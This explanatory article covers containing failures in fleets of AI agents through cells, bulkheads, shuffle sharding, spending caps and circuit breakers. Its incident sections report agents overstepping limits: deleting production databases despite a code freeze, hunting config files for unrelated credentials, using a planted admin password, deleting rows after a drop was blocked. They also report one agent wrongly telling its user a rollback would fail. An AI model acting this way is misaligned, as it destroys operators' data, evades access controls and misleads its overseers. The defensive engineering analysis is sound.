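# Containing fast-moving AI agent failures with cell isolation and circuit breakers

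## How failures spread when many agents run at once

In software engineering, failure containment means keeping a fault in one part of a system from damaging the rest. Engineers who run large online services assume that some part will always be failing. They divide a service into separate copies, called cells, so that a failure in one doesn't affect the others. They also use circuit breakers, which stop calls to a part that keeps failing, and load shedding, which refuses work the system could not finish anyway. These patterns were developed for web servers, databases and other conventional programs. Operators now also run AI agents, sometimes thousands at once and often on a single model, and it is less clear which patterns still contain a failure when every part has the same weaknesses.

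An *agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses actions over many steps and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from fixed pipelines, which call a model only at points that a programmer chose beforehand. An agent can handle more variety than software that follows a set plan, but it is often less reliable.

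An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and context, and a *fleet* is all the instances one operator runs. On a busy afternoon, a retailer might run five hundred instances of a single customer-service agent, each in a separate conversation but all with the same model, instructions and code.

Fleet sizes vary widely. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used agents to build a web browser from scratch. The engineer behind the project told Simon Willison (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026) that at the peak about 2,000 agents ran at once for a week, with about 300 on each machine. OpenAI used a larger fleet in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), the agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly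 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model with the work, so a weakness in that model was presumably present in all 10,000 agents. Both were research projects at AI companies, and ordinary firms seem to run far fewer agents. Salesforce, which sells agent software, surveyed 1,050 IT leaders and found an average of 12 agents per organisation, though that figure probably counts kinds of agent rather than running instances.

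### Flaws, triggers and two ways of failing together

A *flaw* is a lasting defect in a model, a program or an instruction. It does no harm until a *trigger*, such as an odd input, an event or a surge of load, sets it off. For example, a payroll program that mishandles leap years runs correctly until 29 February triggers the flaw. A *shared flaw* is a defect in the model, instructions or code that every instance uses.

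The *blast radius* of a failure is the share of users, data or systems that it can affect. In Cursor's layout, a crash on one machine would have stopped about 300 of the 2,000 agents, a blast radius of 15 per cent. A defect in a model that all 2,000 used could have affected every one of them.

Many parts of a system can fail at nearly the same time for two reasons. In a *cascading failure*, each part that fails makes others more likely to fail. For example, a server crashes, its traffic moves to neighbouring servers, and the extra load crashes them too. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause brings down all the parts directly. If the first part had not failed, the rest would have survived in a cascade but would still have failed from a common cause.

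The right remedy depends on whether failures cascade or have a common cause. Cutting the connections between parts stops a cascade, but it doesn't stop failures from a common cause, which don't spread through those connections. A common cause also makes spare parts and second opinions much less useful. Suppose five checkers each miss one bad transaction in ten. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same one with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the misses all come from a single shared flaw, the probability is one in ten, and four of the checkers add nothing. Isolating cells limits how far a trigger reaches but doesn't remove a flaw that every cell contains.

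### Four kinds of failure

Failures in a fleet of agents fall into four kinds, and a pattern that contains one of them may be useless against another.

A *dependency failure* begins outside the agents, in a service they need. tianpan.co's *Agent Fleet Concurrency* (2026) describes thirty agents that compete for one pool of database connections, one file system, one downstream service and one rate budget (the number of calls a provider allows in a given time). If the database goes down, all thirty stop, even if each agent is working well. The agents may also overload the database themselves. Cockroach Labs, a database vendor with an interest in the subject, points out that a single user request to a group of agents can set off dozens of operations on other systems within seconds.

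Michael Nygard's *Failure Comes in Flavors*, written years before such agents existed, describes the same situation with two services, Foo and Bar, that both rely on a third, Baz. If Baz goes down, Foo and Bar fail with it, which Nygard classes as a cascading failure. But a surge of demand in Foo, or bad code there, can also exhaust Baz and deny service to Bar, even if Foo and Bar never exchange a message. Thirty agents sharing one database are all exposed to this kind of failure, and any of them may cause it.

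In a *single-instance failure*, one instance goes wrong while the others carry on. Cursor's browser project had a mild case. One of the agents switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the part of the browser that runs it was still incomplete. Lin described this to Willison as the agents' own decision. Someone could undo the change by reversing a setting, so it did little harm. An instance that deletes the wrong directory is also a single-instance failure. How much an instance can damage depends on its permissions, and if they are broad, the damage may be extensive.

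A *shared-flaw failure* happens when a common trigger sets off the same flaw in many instances. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse", and their example is a fraud-detection system with five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Criminals find a turn of phrase that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. An operator who relies on disagreement between agents to detect errors will get no warning. Reid and colleagues also consider it normal for agents to share a base model, since making them different takes resources and gives up the convenience of maintaining a single model.

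The fourth kind is the *passed-on error*, where one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, the planning agent reorganises the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. These three agents did their jobs correctly, but they were working from a number ten times too large.

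Reid and colleagues invented the fraud and factory cases to explain how failures spread, so neither is evidence of how often such failures happen. The cases show separate mechanisms, since the fraud agents would have failed without communicating and the factory agents would have failed even on four different models. A real fleet can combine the two. If the purchasing agent had checked the original chart but run on the same model as the forecaster, it might well have misread the chart in the same way.

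### Harm as a product of reach, rate and time

Agents act faster than people can follow, and a simple product shows why that matters:

harmful actions = instances affected × actions per minute × minutes to detect, decide and stop

The last factor is the sum of three delays: the time it takes to notice the fault, the time a person or a program takes to decide that stopping is worth the interruption, and the time the command takes to reach every instance. For example, suppose a fault affects all 1,000 instances in a fleet, and each performs 2 actions a minute. If the operator needs 15 minutes to stop them, they take 1,000 × 2 × 15 = 30,000 harmful actions.

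Each containment pattern mainly reduces one of the factors. Cells reduce the first, the number of instances affected, because a trigger that stays inside one cell cannot reach instances in the others. Rate limits reduce the second by capping how often an instance may act. Circuit breakers and *fleet halts* (commands that stop every instance, or every instance of one kind) reduce the third. The table continues the illustration and assumes ten equal cells wherever the fleet is divided into cells.

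| Arrangement | Instances affected | Actions per minute | Minutes | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 1,000 | 2 | 15 | 30,000 |
| Cells; trigger reaches one cell | 100 | 2 | 15 | 3,000 |
| Rate limit of one action a minute | 1,000 | 1 | 15 | 15,000 |
| Breaker or halt after 3 minutes | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 6,000 |
| All three; trigger reaches one cell | 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| All three; trigger reaches every cell | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 3,000 |

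The bottom two rows have the same controls, but the harm differs by a factor of ten. A shared flaw can produce the worse result whenever all the cells encounter its trigger at about the same time, such as a date or a web page that every instance reads. The rate limit and the breaker still help in that case, but separating the agents into cells does not.

The formula treats all actions as equally harmful, although a single payment to the wrong account may matter more than thousands of clumsy edits. It also assumes that the number of affected instances stays constant, but that number grows when instances pass an error on. Suppose that one instance is wrong in the first minute and that the number doubles every minute as others act on bad output. If each takes 2 actions a minute, the total after *T* minutes is 2 × (2^*T* − 1), or 62 harmful actions after five minutes and 2,046 after ten. Stopping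 at five minutes instead of ten therefore prevents 97 per cent of the harmful actions, compared with half if the number of instances were fixed.

Real fleets can be much faster than two actions a minute per instance would suggest. Cursor's browser agents were making thousands of commits (saved changes to the code) per hour in January 2026. In July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) discussed failure modes at 1,000 commits per second. Fifteen minutes at that rate would produce 900,000 commits, more than any team of people could read afterwards.

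People may also need more time to decide. Lin told Willison that operators could not steer the browser agents once a run had begun, only stop them. An operator who half-suspects a fault then has to choose between discarding a week-long run and letting it continue, and may well hesitate. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects something worse from agents that act as first responders to outages (*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, 2026). In this scenario, the agents meet a fault they cannot fix and make it worse by trying. People join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. This is a forecast not yet supported by a real incident, but it plausibly explains how the 15 minutes in the illustration could become several hours.

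### Where the patterns come from

The names come from older kinds of engineering. An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when too much flows through a wire. The software version came into general use through Nygard's *Release It!* (2018; first edition 2007), a book on keeping software running under real conditions. API Evangelist's *Circuit Breaker* gives part of the credit to Hystrix, a Netflix software library. According to *Distributed Application Architecture Patterns*, the metaphor is a slight stretch and its vocabulary can mislead software developers. For instance, a "closed" breaker lets calls through.

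Nygard was mostly thinking of dependency failures. In *Failure Comes in Flavors*, these are services that have become slow, overloaded or unreachable, and the breaker is meant to stop callers from waiting on them and sending more requests. Nygard did not promise a cure even for these failures, and told readers that with any such measure "you are buying time". Unlike an overloaded server, an agent that has gone wrong may still answer promptly and in the right format, so a breaker that counts failed calls would not detect the problem.

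A ship's bulkheads are walls that divide the hull into watertight compartments, so that a hole floods one compartment and the ship stays afloat. In software, a *bulkhead* is any fixed division of resources that stops one part of a system from using up or damaging another part's resources. Nygard's advice was to "save part of the ship, at least", with divisions ranging from groups of threads inside one program to whole pools of servers. Large cloud operators such as Amazon Web Services have since extended the idea by dividing entire services into cells, each a complete copy of the service that handles a fixed part of the work.

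## Cells and bulkheads

An online shop might run its ordering system on a group of servers and a database. If it divides the system into ten cells, it has ten groups of servers and ten databases, and each customer belongs to one cell. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has used this design for more than a decade, describes the design's parts and drawbacks in *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023).

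### How a cell-based service works

The designers first choose a *partition key*, the piece of information that determines which cell handles a request. A customer number often works well, because nearly every request includes it and one customer's orders rarely involve another customer's. A poor key splits a single request among several cells. If the shop divided its orders by product, for example, a basket of five products might need five cells.

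A *router* reads the key and forwards the request. The simplest router looks up each customer in a table. Another kind turns the customer number into a hash (a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input), divides it by the number of cells and uses the remainder as the cell number. With ten cells, a hash of 4,327 leaves a remainder of 7, so the request goes to cell 7. This method needs almost no stored data, but adding an eleventh cell would change the remainder for about 91 per cent of customers, and their data would have to move. A common remedy is to hash customers into tens of thousands of fixed buckets and keep a small table of which cell holds each bucket. AWS also recommends a list of exceptions, so that operators can quarantine a troublesome customer.

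All the cells depend on the router, so AWS wants it to be "the thinnest possible layer", with no logic for handling prices or orders. A separate *control plane* creates cells and assigns customers to them. If the router holds its map in memory, it can keep forwarding requests while the control plane is down, but nobody can add a customer or a cell until the control plane is back.

Each cell has a fixed maximum size. It must be big enough for the largest customer and small enough for engineers to test at full load. Simulating the traffic of an entire large service is usually too expensive, but engineers can load a single cell until it breaks to find its limit. When the cells fill up, the operator adds another and leaves the existing ones at their tested size. A customer who outgrows a cell needs either a dedicated cell or a finer partition key, such as customer and region together.

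Cells share no data and, ideally, never call one another. AWS encourages its users to give each cell a separate cloud account. Because cells don't share data, an operator moving a customer to another cell has to copy the data there, make that copy the authoritative one, redirect the customer's requests and only then delete the old data.

In AWS's standard example, ten cells handle 100 requests. If one cell fails, 90 per cent of the requests are unaffected. But if each cell fails as often as a single large system would, say once a year, the average customer still has one outage a year. AWS expects failures to become rarer and shorter too, because engineers have tested every cell to its limit and have fewer machines to search when something breaks. That is plausible, but AWS supports it with reasoning, not outage figures. The surer benefit is that the whole service seldom fails at once, and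 the operator has a chance to protect the other nine cells when one is in trouble.

### Bulkheads inside a service

The same idea works on a smaller scale. A program usually keeps a pool of open database connections and lends them to requests as they arrive. Suppose the shop has one pool of 100 connections, and its monthly sales reports start taking several minutes each. The reports can occupy all 100 connections and stop customers from paying, even if the database could handle their payments. If the shop instead reserves 80 connections for payments and 20 for reports, slow reports can use up only their own 20. The drawback is that payments cannot borrow idle report connections on a busy day.

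*Workload Isolation with Queue Sharding* (Perham, 2019) describes a similar arrangement for background jobs, with separate queues for critical, default and bulk work. If one user adds 100,000 jobs to the bulk queue, critical and default jobs carry on as normal, but everyone else's bulk jobs may wait an hour or two because the queues don't separate one user's jobs from another's. Giving every user a private set of workers would do that, but few services could afford it.

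### Shuffle sharding and the poison request

AWS developed *shuffle sharding*, a cheaper way to isolate customers from each other's failures, while building Route 53, its service for translating domain names into network addresses. Each customer gets a small random selection of workers. The selections overlap, but two customers rarely get exactly the same workers.

The method is most useful against a *poison request*, which crashes any worker that handles it. Bray (2019), in *On Sharding*, called the problem "not rare at all". Suppose eight workers run the same code, which crashes when it reads a malformed date. Customer A sends an order with such a date. Worker 1 crashes, so A's software gets no reply and sends the order again. This time it goes to worker 2, which also crashes. After six more attempts, all eight workers are down and no customer has service.

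Ordinary sharding would divide the eight workers into four fixed pairs. Customer A's order could then reach only the two workers in A's pair, and a quarter of the customers would lose service. With shuffle sharding, each customer gets any two of the eight workers, so there are 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. If A has workers 1 and 4, both crash, and the effect on another customer depends on how many of those two workers it shares with A.

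| Workers in common with A | Number of pairs | Probability | Effect on the other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1/28 (4%) | No service |
| One | 2 × 6 = 12 | 12/28 (43%) | One worker left |
| None | 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 | 15/28 (54%) | No effect |

In AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, assigning each customer to one of the 28 possible pairs of eight workers limits a failure to 1/28 of customers, seven times better than the 1/4 affected with fixed pairs. An older AWS post, *Shuffle Sharding*, has 56 pairs because it counts workers 1 and 4 separately from workers 4 and 1.

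The 1/28 figure holds only if the software used by customers in the middle row tries the second worker when the first fails to answer. Otherwise, about half their requests will fail. The remaining worker also needs enough spare capacity for the extra load.

The odds improve quickly with more workers. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each customer domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. If an attack on one domain overwhelms its four servers, every other domain still has at least two working.

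All this assumes that few customers cause trouble at the same time. If two customers send poison requests to the eight workers, the chance that a third loses both of its workers rises from 4 to about 16 per cent. Four such customers can crash all eight workers if their pairs don't overlap. Brooker (2026) makes the same assumption about a design that combines shuffle sharding with fair queues, which provides strong isolation if only a small portion of customers are "noisy neighbors". That design also reshuffles the selections from time to time, so that no customer has a noisy neighbour for long. Reshuffling would be a bad idea against a poison request, since it would send the request to workers it hadn't yet reached.

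Shuffle sharding does not repair the code, so every worker still has the flaw after the incident. The harm stays small only because the trigger comes from one customer.

The same holds for a fleet of agents running on one model. Suppose the model wrongly issues a refund whenever it reads a certain phrase. Partitioning the fleet by customer confines the mistake to one cell if the phrase is in one customer's email, but gives no protection if the phrase is in a product manual that every instance consults. An operator choosing a partition key should therefore consider where harmful inputs are likely to come from, as well as how the work divides.

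### What to separate when the parts are agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public records, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which model behaviour causes harm in combination with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. An operator with a single model can still divide these other components between cells.

Many operators begin by running each instance in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and processes. This prevents instances from overwriting each other's files but does little to protect the outside systems they can reach. If a thousand instances in separate containers share an administrator's token, they are in effect one large cell, because any of them can damage everything the token gives access to.

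| Resource | What can happen if instances share it | A possible division |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One instance can act on every customer's systems | A short-lived credential for one customer and one environment |
| Data and backups | One deletion removes both | A database per cell, and backups in an account that no agent can enter |
| Tools | An agent can use a function that its task never required | A separate list of tools for each kind of task |
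| Network reach | A test task can call a production system | A list of permitted addresses for each cell |
| Memory | A false note from one task misleads later ones | A separate memory for each customer or cell |
| Spending | One runaway instance uses up the whole budget | A cap for each instance and each cell |
| Quota with the model provider | One busy cell leaves the others unable to call the model | A reserved part of the quota for each cell |

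The model-call quota is easy to overlook because it belongs to the provider's account and not to any machine. If a fleet is allowed 10,000 calls a minute, one cell stuck in a loop can use most of them. Limiting each of ten cells to 1,000 calls a minute would leave the other nine working.

Spending limits matter even for a single agent. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 coding-agent failures from users' reports on GitHub, 170 of which involved data loss. In a case without data loss, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a small development database on Microsoft's cloud. It chose an enterprise version at $375 a month and duplicated several other services. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for a setup that should have cost about $30. A monthly cap would have exposed the mistake much sooner.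 People post these reports mainly when something has gone wrong, so the study shows what kinds of damage occur but not how often.

Cells usually share the model, the instructions, the agent's code, the model provider and the control plane that starts the instances. Other things, such as credentials, stay shared out of habit. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) gives an anonymised account of three developers who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. The same environments held credentials for production databases, and two of the agents issued commands to delete production tables. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, so nobody lost anything and the company recorded no security incident, but it had been relying on the agents to choose the right tables.

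### Accidents in production

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, but the agent deleted the application's production database. It also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025).

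The system lacked a division between development and production, so an agent working on the code could also delete live data. The freeze was only an instruction to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of the development and production databases, which he said would "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. That holds for an agent on a development task, but one with a legitimate task in production could still delete the wrong data.

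An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, is better documented because both the company and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts. The founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. With one call to Railway, it then deleted the production volume and the backups stored on it. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

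Several divisions were missing here. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave access to everything in the account, so nothing separated staging from production. The backups were inside the volume they were supposed to protect. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that it did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the set-up process had not made the right choice obvious. Railway kept disaster-recovery copies at another site and recovered all the data.

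After PocketOS lost its volume, Railway also added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its programming interface, which agents use. Customers who deleted a volume through the website could already cancel within 48 hours, but deletions through the interface were immediate. Another customer had lost a volume that way eleven days before PocketOS did, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee confirmed that such deletions had no grace period. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake that an agent makes in seconds, whatever credential the agent holds.

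Keeping systems separate may cost little, as an earlier accident shows. Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, was moving a second website to AWS and managed both projects with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. According to Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Claude Code advised keeping the projects apart, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On 26 February 2026 the agent ran Terraform's destroy command to remove some duplicates. It was using an old record of the infrastructure that included the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database and its automatic snapshots. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it a day later. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage and runs every destructive command by hand.

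The facts of AWS's own accident are more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. Employees also told the newspaper about a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

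The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. The Verge, quoted in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, reported that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. Nothing, therefore, separated the agent's authority from the engineer's. Amazon points out that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. A person would perhaps not have chosen to delete the environment, though. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. The isolation between its regions did work, and the other 38 regions were unaffected.

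In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described another of these accidents, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

### Permissions and backups under test

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) points out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases the instructions failed and a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. The paper then measures how much such layers help.

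In the first part of the study, a script rather than an AI model carried out up to 21 typical mistakes on each of four databases. Of the 80 combinations of mistake and database, 68 permanently destroyed protected records when there were no backups, and none did with the minimum backup each vendor recommends. The researchers treat this as a check that the recommended backup procedures work, because they took each backup just before the mistake, so there was no newer work to lose.

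The second part used real agents, and restricting their permissions reduced permanent loss of original records on one database but not the other. On Valkey, a fast data store, agents with full access permanently destroyed original records in 48 of 432 trials, and agents with restricted accounts did so in none. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the figure was 21 of 432 with either kind of account. Nearly all the Valkey losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account could not use. On PostgreSQL, the restricted account could still delete rows, because ordinary work requires it. When PostgreSQL blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table, the agent sometimes deleted the table's rows instead (6 of 36 paired trials of one task). The restrictions did protect a backup copy stored next to the original data.

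In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents also found and used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted. In the scripted tests, neither restricted permissions nor a filter on dangerous commands stopped a staging clean-up from running against production, because one account could write to both. Separate accounts would presumably have stopped it.

Kaya and colleagues used small models that run on a laptop, so the rates they found are a poor guide to what stronger agents would do. But the permissions work the same way for any model. A restricted account can prevent whole categories of action, but it can't block mistaken deletions without also blocking correct ones.

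### Costs and limits

The main drawback of dividing a service is that it needs more spare capacity. Eight workers in one pool can absorb the loss of any one of them if each normally runs at no more than 87.5 per cent of its capacity. If workers are split into fixed pairs, each must be able to take over its partner's entire load, so neither can run above 50 per cent. The same traffic would then need 14 workers instead of 8. With agents, reserved model quota can also sit idle in one cell while another runs short. There is more to administer too, because ten cells need ten sets of credentials, budgets and backups, and a single token with too much authority is enough to undo the isolation between them.

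All the cells share the router, which AWS calls a single point of failure. In a fleet of agents, the router is the program that hands out tasks. Assigning tasks by looking up the customer number is safer than having a model read each request and choose the agents. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope* lists complex router logic among the common mistakes, and a model is extremely complex. Unlike the lookup, a model would also read the same customer text as the agents behind it and might well share their flaws, so a single harmful message could disrupt the assignment of work to every cell.

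Features that span several cells weaken the isolation between them. AWS's reference design has a central dashboard, a store that collects data from every cell and a rebalancer that moves customers between cells. Most companies need at least some of these features, but they aren't equally dangerous. An agent that can only read the dashboard might leak information about every customer, but it cannot delete their records. An agent with the rebalancer's credentials could delete them, and its blast radius would be the whole service. The same is true of a maintenance agent that cleans up every cell's database, even if the operator has carefully separated the other agents.

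Cells also do little about dependency failures, which AWS did not design them to handle. If a company places each cell in one of three data-centre zones and a zone goes down, a third of its customers have no service until the zone recovers, unless the company has paid for copies elsewhere. For agents, the most important dependency is the model provider. When it fails, all ten cells stop at once, and a second provider helps only if the operator has already tested the agents on its models.

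## Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers keep programs from waiting on a service that has stopped responding. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, gives an example in which every call to a broken service takes two seconds to time out. A worker that normally handles five requests a second can then handle only one every two seconds, although nothing is wrong with the worker itself. A breaker, which sits between the caller and the service, ends the waiting by stopping the calls, then tests whether to resume them. (Zou and colleagues (2024) also used the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated way of training models to refuse harmful requests.)

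### The three states

A breaker is a state machine that moves between three states by fixed rules. When *closed*, it lets calls through and records the result of each one. When *open*, it rejects every call immediately. When *half-open*, it lets a few test calls through to find out whether the service has recovered.

An engineer chooses four main settings: how many recent calls the breaker considers (the window), what share of them must fail before it opens (the threshold), how long it waits before testing, and how many test calls it allows. *CircuitBreaker*, the manual for the Java library resilience4j, lists defaults of 100 calls, 50 per cent, 60 seconds and 10 test calls.

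Suppose the agents in one cell of an online shop use a tool that looks up parcels, and together they make ten calls a second. The tool breaks at 14:00:00 and returns an error to every call. With the default settings, this happens:

| Time | State | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Closed | The tool breaks, and calls still go through |
| 14:00:05 | Open | 50 of the last 100 calls have failed, so the breaker rejects new ones |
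| 14:01:05 | Half-open | Ten test calls go through and fail |
| 14:01:06 | Open | The breaker starts another 60-second wait |
| 14:01:30 | Open | The tool recovers, but the breaker still rejects calls |
| 14:02:06 | Half-open | Ten test calls go through and succeed |
| 14:02:07 | Closed | Normal service resumes |

Only 60 calls reach the broken tool, instead of 900. However, the breaker also rejects about 360 calls after the tool has recovered. A shorter wait would reduce that number but send more test calls to a tool that may not have recovered. As a compromise, Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* suggests starting with a wait of a few seconds and lengthening it if the fault persists.

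Agents complicate this because they decide for themselves what to do after a rejected call, whereas a conventional program responds as its programmer chose. An agent may look for a way around the obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had done much the same.

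One remedy is to let ordinary code make the choice. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) puts a breaker on each tool, and when one opens, a route-finding algorithm picks another way to complete the task. After the tool recovers, the system gradually returns traffic to it. *HiveMind* (2026) uses one breaker for many agents that share a model service, so that each agent doesn't have to discover an outage separately. The breaker waits ten seconds, then allows a single test call.

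A breaker's test call can have real effects. A test lookup is harmless, but a test payment moves real money and may go through even if it appears to fail. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* points out that a timeout doesn't prove that a call had no effect. Where a tool offers a special health check, the breaker can use that instead of a real call.

### Breakers in a system of cells

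Reliability engineers disagree about how useful breakers are. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues that they can defeat the purpose of cells because they "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures." He gives the example of a database divided alphabetically among three groups of servers. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the A–H group, while the other two work normally. If a breaker treats the whole database as down, Jane and Tracy lose service even though their servers still work. If it doesn't, it serves no purpose.

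Adjusting the threshold of a single breaker for all cells doesn't help. In a shop with ten equal cells, if one cell fails completely, about 10 per cent of all calls fail. A breaker with a threshold of 50 per cent would stay closed, and customers in the failed cell would keep waiting. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would open and cut off the nine healthy cells too.

The usual reply is to have one breaker per cell or dependency. Semian, Shopify's breaker library, gives each resource its own identifier, such as "mysql_shard_1" for one part of a divided database. Brooker objects that callers mostly don't know, and shouldn't know, how the service they call is divided. But in a cell-based system, the router knows which cell will handle each request, so it could hold a breaker for each one. This seems to answer the objection, but it would add logic to a component that AWS wants to keep as thin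 as possible.

Dividing the breakers also leaves each one with less data. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) simulated 100 clients that each used their own breaker to decide whether to retry failed calls. The breakers began to open at about half the intended failure rate, because a few chance failures are a large percentage of a small sample. Spreading the same traffic over 1,000 clients made the problem worse.

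Agent instances resemble those 1,000 clients because they are numerous and often short-lived, and each may call a given tool only a few times. Requiring a minimum number of calls prevents false trips but can stop the breaker from ever opening. With resilience4j's default minimum of 100, an instance that used a tool five times an hour would need 20 hours before its breaker could open. It makes more sense for all the instances in a cell to share one breaker. Brooker warns that sharing adds complexity because clients would have to find and talk to one another, but this matters less if the agents already send their tool calls through a common gateway.

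Amazon's Builders' Library article also criticizes breakers for introducing "modal behavior", meaning that the system works one way when the breaker is closed and another way when it is open. Engineers rarely see the second mode, find it hard to test, and may discover during an outage that it slows recovery. Amazon prefers to cap retries, which prevents floods of repeated calls without cutting off first attempts.

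A safeguard that seldom acts can also be broken without anyone noticing. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a system that sets spending limits for agents before they run. After proving their results about it, the researchers found a defect in their enforcement code, even though everything an operator could inspect was correct. They say the only question that would have revealed it is which test fails if somebody deletes the enforcement. That question is worth asking of any breaker, and an operator can also open one deliberately at a quiet time and watch what the agents do.

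### When every call succeeds

A classic circuit breaker counts errors and delays, so it does not detect an agent deleting the wrong records if the requests return success codes. When PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database, a breaker between the agent and Railway would have recorded the deletion as a success. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that a 30-hour outage followed.

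Tools can also return wrong data without reporting an error. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests how models respond to such faults. In one case, a tool returned corrupted sensor readings, and a model passed the bad value straight to the function that adjusts the temperature. In another, a model recognised that the data was corrupt and carried on anyway.

Adding more conventional checks may not solve this. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in a live agent system that had circuit breakers, 827 governance checks and 4,286 unit tests. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) recounts a second-hand story about four research agents, two of which sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days. Nothing crashed or timed out, every health check passed, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived.

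A breaker for agents therefore needs something else to count.

#### Money and irreversible actions

The simplest substitute is a cap on each action. Typical quantities to cap are the number of database rows touched, the amount of money and the number of outside recipients (*Insuring Every Action*, 2026). A system can also replace an action with something safer instead of refusing it. For example, it can do a trial run that shows the proposed changes without making them.

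A cap on each action doesn't limit what many agents do together. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of total exposure a day. A supplier's price alert then prompted all the agents to buy at once. Every order was within the $50,000 cap, but total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

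Mohammadi also tried a breaker that halted the fleet once observed losses reached the limit. Total losses came to 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss figures instantly, but 2.2 times the limit when the figures arrived 50 time steps late, which was hardly better than having no breaker. The buying rush lasted only 50 steps, so it was already over when the figures reached the breaker.

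A shared budget worked better than individual caps. Before each purchase, a program outside the agents' control estimated how much money the company could lose after any refund or resale, and refused purchases that would take the total over the limit. Actual exposure stayed near 0.48 times the limit at every fleet size. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small payments got all of it past the individual caps, but only $459,000 past the budget.

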